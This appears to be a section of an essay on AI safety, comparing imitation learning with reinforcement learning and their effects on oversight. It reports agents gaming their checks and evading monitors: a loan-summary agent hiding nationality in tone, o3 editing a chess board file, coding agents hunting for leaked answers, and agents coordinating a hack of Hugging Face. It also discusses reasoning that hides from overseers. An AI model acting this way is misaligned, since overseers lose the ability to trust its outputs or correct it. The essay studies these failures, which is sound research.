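The later rewards give the agent foresight, but they also reward it for setting up a hack. MONA removes them and trains the agent to maximize only

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what actually happens as a result. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

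For example, an agent might write tests for a program and then write the program. An overseer can check that the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough, so it gives 0.9 to both a thorough set and a trivial one. The program later earns 0.5 on the thorough tests or 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary RL trains the agent on the total reward, which is 1.4 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the overseer's score, which is 0.9 either way, so the agent has no incentive to write trivial tests, even if the overseer would not notice the cheating.

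### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at the problems for training to improve it. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary RL was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. This agent earned less reward in training but did better on separate tests that neither agent had written.

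In the second experiment, the agent summarized a loan application and then used only its summary to accept or reject the applicant. The experimenters had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. They did not want the agent to use nationality, so another model penalized any mention of it in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one cost 1 point, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average at most

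0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The agent trained with ordinary RL scored well above this, close to the maximum of 1. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the monitor did not detect it. It described a Welsh teacher's debts as low compared with her income, which barely exceeded her expenses, but warned that an English teacher with the same finances had very little money left over. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

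The experimenters also found that the agent would hide nationality even without a penalty. In one run they accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality, and it still used the tone of the summary instead. They think its earlier training had made it unlikely to mention nationality at all.

The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game after the first box, but the agent can block its view and push in a second box for more reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analyses the released results, in which ordinary RL led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of games and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent.

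These results show that supervision does not always make a system less useful. In the programming task, the less restricted agent programmed worse because it had learned to satisfy a flawed measure. A rival would have the same problem and could fix it only after noticing it. But all three tasks were designed to make cheating possible, and two had only two steps.

### Better than the expert, worse than Move 37

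MONA also has a theoretical advantage over imitation if the overseer can accurately predict how well an expert would do from any situation. In chess, an imitator makes the expert's move, while a MONA agent chooses the legal move that would lead to the best expected result if the expert played on from there. The expert's own move is one of the options, so the MONA agent's expected result is never worse than the expert's and may be better. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for any task under the same assumption.

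Full RL can still do better, because it can discover plans that the overseer would not recognize as good. Top players first took AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016 for a mistake and later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible for MONA to learn, because no human could have foreseen its value. MONA therefore falls between imitation and unrestricted optimization. It can do things no expert would have thought of, as long as someone can see in advance why they are worth doing.

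The developer can give the agent more foresight by also letting it learn from the rewards of the next few steps. In the box-pushing task, this helped when the overseer's estimates were unreliable, but the agent started cheating again if it could look far enough ahead. It also cheated again when the overseer's estimates were based on results. When the experimenters let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the copy's reward as the approval for the summary, the agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries.

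The method doesn't prevent an agent from cheating within a single step. In the programming task, an agent sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make each step look as good as possible. A reader raised Yudkowsky's objection, asking whether the agent would just learn to fool its judges. Shah replied that he did not expect this from fairly weak agents. He said an overseer might sometimes approve a wrong click on a restaurant's website, but would then approve going back, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. Another member of the team argued that it is easier to fool someone about the result of a task lasting weeks than about one step. Both replies are reasonable, but neither covers an agent much more capable than its overseer.

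In January 2025 the DeepMind team saw MONA as preparation for AI systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems then in use, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. In an online discussion, a critic doubted that companies would accept lower performance to prevent a problem they could not see. A defender answered that companies might see the benefits without recognizing the problem. For example, a coding agent trained by ordinary RL might learn to leave out error checks to make its programs faster, and the company might blame the resulting bugs on bad luck. If an agent trained with MONA produced fewer bugs, the company would have a commercial reason to switch. The critic found this plausible but thought it depended on MONA reducing performance only slightly, and nobody has measured the reduction on a realistic task.

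### When the overseer has to learn

In the box-pushing experiment, the experimenters calculated the overseer's approval by first working out the best way to do the task without cheating, an advantage that real overseers lack. Heath replaced this perfect approval with simple models trained on examples to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what the developers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

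This result is hard to interpret because training lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might make it competent, or teach it to exploit the learned overseer. Perfect approval was available in the original experiment only because someone could already solve the task. For tasks that nobody can solve yet, the foresight would have to come from something like Christiano's amplified overseer, and MONA's experiments did not test whether anyone can build one.

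## What reinforcement learning has added to reasoning models

MONA needs an overseer who can see in advance why each step is useful. Developers don't need one when a computer can check the result, as with a mathematics problem that has a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests. They can reward the model for correct results and let it find its own way to get them. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) credits RL of this kind with most of the recent progress in reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. These models are the closest existing match for the unrestricted optimizers in the competitiveness objection, so comparing them with models that have only learned to predict text is a good way to test whether imitation is a handicap.

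### Sixteen attempts at one question

The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In its simplest form, it starts from a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. The model writes several solutions to the same problem. A program checks each final answer against the known answer, or runs the submitted code against tests. It gives 1 point for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, regardless of whether a person would have reasoned the same way. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

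In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), "better" means better than the group's average. If rᵢ is the reward for solution i, the advantage of that solution is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and four are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has −0.58. Training raises the probability of the correct solutions and lowers that of the incorrect ones in proportion to these advantages. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

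### Training without examples of human reasoning

DeepSeek created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying this method directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on human demonstrations of reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded the model only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model generated 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. The total was about 5.3 million solutions, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played against itself in three days.

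Reinforcement learning raised the average single-attempt score of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7 per cent. Both scores after training are well above the average human competitor's. During training, the model's solutions also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although it was not specifically rewarded for doing so.

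DeepSeek left out human examples because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that a model trained to copy human thought cannot do better than its examples and will not find better ways of reasoning that people don't use. DeepSeek's reason for this design choice is also the competitiveness objection to imitation.

R1-Zero still depended heavily on human writing, because its base model had learned from an enormous amount of text. Its solutions were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To train its main model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of examples written in a more human, conversational style and a reward for keeping to one language. The company accepted a small, measured loss of performance from the language reward to keep the model's reasoning closer to what people expect.

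### One attempt or 256

The rise in R1-Zero's score has two possible explanations. RL may have taught the model to solve problems that were beyond the base model, or it may have made the model reliable at problems the base model could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate these by giving both models many attempts. The measure they use, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

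pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each of them on 2 per cent of attempts. After RL, the model solves one problem on 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the other. Its average success rate over the two problems rises from 2 per cent to 45 per cent.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 50.0% |
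| 35 | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 50.0% |

The RL-trained model does more than 20 times as well on a single attempt. With 35 or more attempts, the base model does better, because it eventually solves both problems while the RL-trained model can no longer solve one of them.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in real models. It compares base models with RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of the mathematics models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 to 32 billion weights. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-weight model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on others from the same collection. After 450 training steps, the share of problems it solved in one attempt had risen from 10.2 to 28.3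 per cent, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts had fallen from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent. Given many attempts at the 30 AIME questions of 2024, another RL-trained model solved 19, while its base model solved those 19 and four more.

A model with many attempts can also guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest questions it answered correctly, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing doesn't explain the result.

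They concluded that RLVR, as developers then practised it, made good solutions easier to sample from the base model but did not create new ones. Their explanation begins with how language differs from Go. There are so many possible texts that a model starting from random words would almost never earn a reward, so RL has to start from what the base model already tends to write. Attempts that differ greatly from the base model's usual output are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so training makes them even less likely.

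Krishnamurthy and colleagues observed this kind of selection directly in small models. They invented an arithmetic with scrambled symbols, so that the models could not rely on what they already knew, and taught them to work forwards from the start of a calculation, backwards from the result, or both. Each method suits a different type of problem. A model that had seen both methods initially chose between them at random, but RL on longer problems taught it which to use, and its accuracy rose to at least 95 per cent. Models that had seen only one method levelled off at about 50 or 60 per cent, and RL never led them to invent the other.

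### Longer training

One reply to Yue and colleagues was that the RL they tested had been too brief and too narrow. ProRL (2025), which introduced a recipe for prolonged RL, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. Such training normally penalizes a model for changing too much from an earlier version of itself. The ProRL recipe regularly replaces that earlier version with a newer one, so the model can keep changing. The paper argued that base models catch up only in fields they already know well, and that RL can add a great deal elsewhere.

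Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Invisible Leash?* by giving ProRL models and their starting model up to 16,384 attempts per question. Across 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model did not, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which gives ProRL's developers some support. On three types of puzzle, the first ProRL model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested.

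There were large improvements in reliability, which the totals do not show. On a hard graph-colouring task, the ProRL model was right on 96 per cent of single attempts and the starting model on 12 per cent, though both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28 per cent with one attempt, compared with 4 per cent for the starting model. With 1,024 attempts, the ProRL model scored 30 per cent and the starting model 40 per cent.

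These figures are weaker evidence about human imitation than they appear. ProRL's starting model had learned from solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained by RL. The comparison therefore shows what more RL adds to a model that already has some of RL's benefits. A model that had learned only from people might have done worse.

Differences in problem difficulty may also explain the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained very small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The models first learned from problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RL did not improve their scores on such problems when they had 128 attempts at each. But when RL used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only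 occasionally, their 128-attempt scores rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which they could almost never solve before.

This explains much of the conflict, because Yue and colleagues mostly used standard tests on subjects covered heavily in base models' training data. Later results on such tests look similar. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and reports that the original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. It also reports that longer training produced a real but modest improvement in reasoning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), practitioners describe cancelling a long RL run after their base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and their RL-trained model solved 19. They had not tried ProRL's recipe and left open whether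 it would have worked.

### Long solutions from reliable steps

RL can produce what looks like a new ability by improving old ones. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). If RL raises its success rate on each step to 70 per cent, it solves the problem about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give this calculation in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* and argue that RLVR creates abilities in this way.

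They tested the idea with four artificial systems of rules, including ones based on the turns of a Rubik's Cube and the rotors of an Enigma machine. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families practised only single operations, for 100 training steps, and then faced problems that combined two to five operations. After RL, the models solved 22.6 per cent of the problems that the original models had failed in all 128 attempts, counting a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. The average success rate on the solved problems was about 60 per cent. The Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some operations they had already mastered.

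A model that fails 128 times in a row may still be able to solve the problem. If its success rate is 0.24 per cent, it has a 73 per cent chance of failing all 128 attempts, but a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 2,048. So the original models might have shown some of the abilities that Wang and colleagues count as new if they had been given more attempts. The improvement is real, but whether it counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the original models are allowed.

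Other experiments give conflicting results on how readily models combine their skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than they had in training, and found solutions with structures they had not seen before. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately, often scoring above 69 per cent on each, usually failed when a problem required both. They scored close to zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

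Training on combined problems helps models solve longer chains of problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes joining two problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the other. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights scored 69 per cent after this training, compared with 40 per cent after training on single problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the scores were 78 and 58 per cent. These are averages over eight attempts, so they show greater reliability but not what the untrained models could have solved with thousands of attempts.

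### Problems on which every attempt fails

A model trained with RLVR cannot learn from a problem until at least one of its attempts succeeds. If its success rate is 2 per cent, it has a 28 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so it will soon start learning from the problem. If its success rate is one in a million, only about one in 60,000 groups of 16 attempts will include a success. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained with ordinary RLVR therefore learn least from the problems most likely to teach them something new.

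Their remedy is a curriculum. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those near the limit of its ability. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's written solutions to a few of these problems, then applied RL to a range of problems that included harder ones. They tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using two years of AIME questions and a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. The curriculum raised the average score with 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

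This is good evidence that training which includes RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve. However, imitation may account for some of the improvement, since the models learned to copy the teacher's solutions before RL began.

In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) combined demonstrations with RL in another way. At the start of training, half of the problems came with two solved examples, and this share gradually fell to zero. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on Q, a programming language used in finance that looks very different from more common languages.

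| Training and help | Problems solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| No RL, no examples | 0.0% |
| No RL, examples in the prompt | 0.4% |
| Ordinary RL | 5.0% |
| RL with examples that gradually disappear | 26.3% |

Demonstrations alone were almost useless here, but they made reinforcement learning about five times as effective. This matters for the competitiveness objection because the builder of an unrestricted optimizer can use both, while the builder of a pure imitator can use only the demonstrations.

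Reinforcement learning (RL) can sometimes extend a model's abilities without a teacher. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes families of programming problems that the original models never solved, even with many attempts. After a long period of almost no reward, the RL-trained models suddenly became nearly perfect at them. The experimenters had helped by giving partial rewards at the beginning, ordering the problems by difficulty, and having the models practise again on earlier experience. The solutions did not come from human demonstrations, although people had designed the training that produced them.

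### When a solution takes a trillion attempts

Wu and colleagues explain that a language model normally gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so even a base model has some chance of writing any finite text, including the proof of any theorem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Their argument relies on their base models having succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, a number anyone could run.

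The argument fails for longer problems. Suppose a solution takes 23 steps and a base model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. It solves the problem about once in a trillion attempts (0.3²³ ≈ 10⁻¹²). If an attempt costs one cent, one success costs about $10 billion. A million copies each making one attempt a minute would need about two years. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95 per cent, the model solves the problem on about 31 per cent of attempts (0.95²³ ≈ 0.31).

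A base model's nonzero chance of solving a problem doesn't show that RL only made an existing ability more reliable, because random typing also has a nonzero chance of producing the solution. When the base model's chance is too small to measure, only the RL-trained model can solve the problem for someone who needs the solution. The dispute over pass@k is therefore informative only when the base model's success rate is high enough to measure.

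### What an imitator would need to keep up

If RL mostly selects among solutions that a base model already produces, an imitator could compensate for not using RL with extra attempts and a good checker. In the example with two problems, the base model needs an average of 50 attempts to solve a problem that the RL-trained model solves in 1.1. By the earlier formula, this 45-fold slowdown would mean a delay of about 16 months if effective computation doubled every three months. This is a serious handicap, though the imitator would also solve the problem that the RL-trained model no longer can.

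If the imitator needs a trillion attempts, the slowdown is about 300 billion-fold and the delay is nearly ten years, even at that rate of growth. Selecting the best of a trillion attempts would also remove the safety guarantee, because it could make a harmful output up to a trillion times as likely.

The imitator does much better with a checker that can judge each step. If it can repeat each step until it is right, 23 steps with a 30 per cent chance of success each take about 77 tries. The RL-trained model needs about 24, so the imitator is only about three times slower. The imitator's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether anyone can recognize a good step before seeing the final result. This is often possible in routine algebra but harder in research, because a valid step can lead nowhere.

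The builder of an imitator could instead look for better demonstrations. Wu and colleagues compared RL with imitation of written solutions, using the same 7-billion-weight model and the same problems. On a test of university-level science and mathematics questions, the RL-trained model scored 40.8 per cent and the imitator 36.0 per cent with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the imitator scored 66.9 per cent and the RL-trained model 55.2 per cent. On all six tests, imitation maintained or increased the number of questions the model could solve.

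Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions could solve more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. Imitation can therefore extend a model's range if the demonstrator is good enough. But this demonstrator was a model that had learned by RL. Copying it passes on abilities that RL produced, along with whatever else the model picked up, so there is no particular reason to expect the resulting model to behave like a trustworthy person.

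The evidence supports a milder form of the objection for short, familiar problems, where RL makes models more reliable but an imitator could achieve the same reliability with more computation. On long problems, small improvements at each step multiply until an imitator can't match the RL-trained model in any realistic number of attempts. Most of the experiments used models with fewer than 33 billion weights, and leading companies have trained much larger ones for much longer.

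### Research mathematics

The best AI systems have since solved problems far harder than the competition problems over which this dispute began. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI published an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that used a construction specialists had not expected.

The proof shows that AI can go beyond what its human teachers had achieved in at least one part of mathematics, but it is weaker evidence of how much RL contributed. Better base models, more computation and more time to work on each problem may also explain much of the newer systems' performance. Apparently no one has published a test in which a base model received the same problem and the same amount of computation, so it is not known whether a pure imitator would have found the proof.

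An imitator that tried to keep up by making more attempts would also need someone to check them. If it made 1,000 attempts at each of 1,000 open problems, it would produce a million manuscripts, and mathematicians would have to read every one that a computer could not judge. The imitator's builder could require formal proofs, but would then need a model good at writing them.

A defender of imitation can reply that no one has built the best possible imitator of a mathematician. The base models in these comparisons imitate all kinds of text, most of it finished work. A model trained on detailed records of how excellent mathematicians think might get each step right much more often, and so need far fewer attempts. But such records would be expensive to collect, while a company using RL needs only problems and a way to check the answers.

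### Where nobody can check the answer

RL's clearest gains are in mathematics and programming, where a computer can give millions of reliable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero was limited at writing and answering open-ended questions because its training had concentrated on tasks with checkable answers. To improve the main model's writing, DeepSeek used both imitation of selected examples and RL with a learned judge of helpfulness. It trained this judge on 66,000 pairs of answers, using another model's choice of the better answer in each pair.

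DeepSeek used the learned judge only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of RL, because longer training against it led the model to exploit its mistakes. For the same reason, the company avoided learned judges altogether for mathematics and code. So where answers can't be checked reliably, the builder of an unrestricted optimizer loses much of RL's advantage and has to rely more on human examples, as the builder of an imitator does.

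None of the studies described here compares imitation with RL on work such as legal advice or economic policy. Wu and colleagues included tasks outside mathematics, such as factual questions and logic puzzles, but those also have answers that someone can mark right or wrong. A proper comparison would train one copy of a model on experts' policy advice and another on experts' ratings of its own advice, then have different experts judge advice from both without knowing which copy wrote it. Even this might mislead, because the copy trained on ratings could have learned to impress experts without giving better advice. Both the comparison and the training are difficult because nobody has a dependable way to tell which answer is best.

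Imitators may still face competition in these fields, because much work without a checkable result includes parts that can be checked. An economist's advice may depend on a statistical model, and a lawyer's on whether a cited case exists. An RL-trained system can gain an advantage on those parts even if it is no better at the final judgement.

A computer can check many parts of AI research, such as whether code runs, how fast a program is and how well a trained model predicts. If RL gives rivals an advantage in those parts, they can build their next systems sooner, and developers who rely on human imitation will fall further behind in every field, including those where RL can't help directly.

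## What remains of the safety case once reinforcement learning is added

A developer who relies on imitation could respond to these advantages by adding RL. Leading companies already do roughly this, training first on human text and then for results. Whether the finished model keeps any of an imitator's safety depends on what RL does to the habits the model learned from people.

### Kind players and high scores

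Byrnes's example of a Pac-Man player that first imitates people who are kind to the ghosts, and is then trained to maximize its score, shows how imitated kindness could disappear. The maze's 240 ordinary dots are worth 10 points each, or 2,400 in total. After swallowing a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the four ghosts for 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points, or 3,000 in total. If the imitator attacks a ghost even once in a thousand opportunities, RL will make attacks more common because they raise the score. With these rewards, Byrnes seems right that the kindness would not last.

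However, RL penalizes few human habits in this way. Rewarding correct algebra would not obviously make a model rude or make it forget what a promise is, and most of the model's concepts still come from human text. Microsoft AI (2026) excluded AI-generated text from the first stage of training for its reasoning model, and credits the stages before RL with giving the model broad competence and knowledge.

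The amount of feedback in RL also supports this view. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million solutions during training. A checker that marks each solution's answer and layout as right or wrong supplies at most 2 bits per solution, or about 1.3 megabytes in all. That is roughly the text of two long novels, far less than the base model had learned from. But reversing a goal takes very little information. A Pac-Man player that starts treating ghosts as targets can keep everything else it has learned about mazes. A language model could likewise keep nearly all its human concepts and lose the few habits that made it safe.

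Base models also lacked the safety guarantee of an exact human copy even before RL. They learn from both honest and dishonest writers, so RL can make an existing dishonest habit more common.

### Passing the test without doing the task

In 2025 and 2026, researchers documented many cases of reward hacking, in which a model trained for results passes a test without doing the intended task. These cases are examples of the X-and-only-X problem, because the developer can check that the output passes but not what else the model was optimizing for.

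*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game, but it tampered with the game in 88 per cent of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried something similar in 36 per cent of 123 runs. A faithful imitator of chess players would usually have played normally and lost.

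*SpecBench* (2026) gives a programming agent a written specification and tests that check each feature separately, but holds back other tests that use the features together, as a customer would. Every leading agent did extremely well on the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. The gap is an imperfect measure of cheating, because some of it is probably honest failure. Making features work together is harder than making them work alone, and human programmers also miss such bugs.

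In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found clearer evidence of intent to bypass the task. Gui gave coding agents unseen problems in an environment where they could not obtain the official solution. Nearly every model searched for it anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to a shortcut the models learned during earlier RL in environments that leaked the answers.

The way RL compares attempts may explain why hard problems encourage the shortcut. DeepSeek's method gives a success more weight when fewer attempts at the same problem succeed. If one of 16 attempts succeeds by cheating and eight succeed honestly, the cheat gets the same weight as each honest success. If all the honest attempts fail, the cheat gets more than four times that weight, and it is the only attempt that training makes more likely.

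Unwanted behaviour has also affected real companies. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The chess and programming cases are milder than Yudkowsky's cube solver with its secret phone signals, because a better test can expose them. A program that did something harmful but passed all the hidden tests would still get a perfect score on *SpecBench*.

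### Keeping the model close to the imitator

Developers often try to preserve the base model's habits by penalizing the RL-trained model for moving away from it. Training then maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(agent‖base model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the agent always takes an action that the base model would take with probability p, the penalty is β ln(1/p). An action that the base model would never take has an infinite penalty, so in principle this could protect the ghosts.

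The weakness is that the base model only predicts the trusted people. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue that an advanced agent could exploit the predictor's uncertainty. If the people never perform some harmful act, a cautious predictor with data from 1,000 similar situations might still give the act a probability of about 1 in 1,000, for a penalty of 6.9β. In an unfamiliar situation it might give a probability of 1 in 10, and the penalty would fall to 2.3β. By entering unfamiliar situations, the agent could do things the people would never do while staying close to the model that predicts them. Cohen and colleagues considered the systems of the time too weak to show exactly this failure, but they trained a language model by RL and found evidence that the argument is relevant in practice. Their alternative relies on the imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. One reader doubted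 that people would want such a tight limit, since they might gladly reward a cure for malaria that involved steps they would never have taken themselves.

### Whether the written reasoning still explains the answer

An imitator that solves problems by writing down human steps lets an overseer follow its work. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring this written reasoning, or chain of thought, can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually rewards only the final answer, which leaves the model free to write almost anything before it.

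Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether the reasoning stays useful. To find out whether a model relies on it, they cut the reasoning short at each token and measured how likely the model already was to give its final answer. Their measure is

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summing from k = 1 to T,

where T is the length of the reasoning, pₖ is the probability of the final answer after k tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the model has settled on its answer before it starts writing, all the probabilities are the same and CIR is zero. The researchers also gave the reasoning to another model, with the answer removed, to see whether it reached the same conclusion with and without the original question. If it did, they counted the reasoning as sufficient.

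After training on 40 kinds of puzzle, a model with 3 billion weights became more accurate, but CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well as one trained to reason first. Not needing the reasoning may be harmless in itself, since a person who knows that 7 times 8 is 56 doesn't need to work it out. But an overseer who reads such reasoning learns little about where the answer came from.

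A little imitation before RL largely fixed the problem. On eight of the worst tasks, 64 worked examples raised sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65 by the end of RL, and accuracy improved too. The examples came from o3-mini, a reasoning model, so this was not imitation of people. Yu and colleagues also improved the reasoning without examples, and with no loss of accuracy, by rewarding either measure. Readable reasoning therefore doesn't require imitation, but developers have to train for it.

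### Drifting away from human language

RL can also change the model's language. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define drift as the average KL(people‖model) over a set of prompts. They prove that drift has a finite limit when a model trains on a fixed set of written examples, because the training covers every word of the reasoning. Drift has no limit under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because the reasoning can become arbitrarily strange as long as the answers are right.

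Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that readable reasoning may reduce performance. This result is less alarming than it sounds because, as they acknowledge, the drift in the proof can come entirely from the answers. Suppose people get a question wrong 10 per cent of the time. A model that is wrong once in 1,000 attempts diverges from them by 0.37 nats on the answer alone, and a model that is wrong once in a million diverges by 1.06. The divergence grows without limit as the errors disappear, even if the model writes perfect English. Sullivan and Koller still count a change in how reasoning leads to answers as language drift.

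Their experiments are more informative about what happens in practice. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on school-level word problems, by imitation or by RLVR, and had other models guess each answer from part of the reasoning.

| Model | Base model's accuracy | After RLVR | Reasoning compared with imitation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | Harder to follow |
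| Gemma | 3% | 12% | Harder to follow |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | About the same |

The base figures count a question as solved if the model's first or last answer was correct. Qwen could already do much of the task, and its training score improved mostly because it learned to stop after answering. Its reasoning hardly drifted. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their reasoning did drift. Separately trained copies of these two models were also worse at following one another's reasoning after RLVR than after imitation, so each copy had apparently drifted differently.

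If larger models behave the same way, RL preserves human-like reasoning best where it adds least to a model's abilities. That would make it harder for a developer to gain RL's advantages while keeping the imitator's transparency. But the experiment used one dataset and very small models, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that RLVR can make reasoning easier to monitor without any special effort.

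### Better prediction also hides reasoning

Imitation is not always better for transparency. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studies how well models reason without writing anything down. This ability improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

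where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. Lowering perplexity is the aim of pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. So a better imitator has less need to show its work. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for this relationship.

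The finding fits Yudkowsky's argument that a good predictor has to do much of its thinking before it writes the next word. Models with lower perplexity are also generally more capable, so the result may reflect capability more than imitation. The distinction matters little to an overseer, because a pure imitator would become harder to read as it improved, even without RL.

RL seems to have more effect on how well a model can control what its reasoning shows. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little of this control, and that it declined with further post-training. The November study found that RL and training on model-generated data can increase it. The effect probably depends on how developers do this training.

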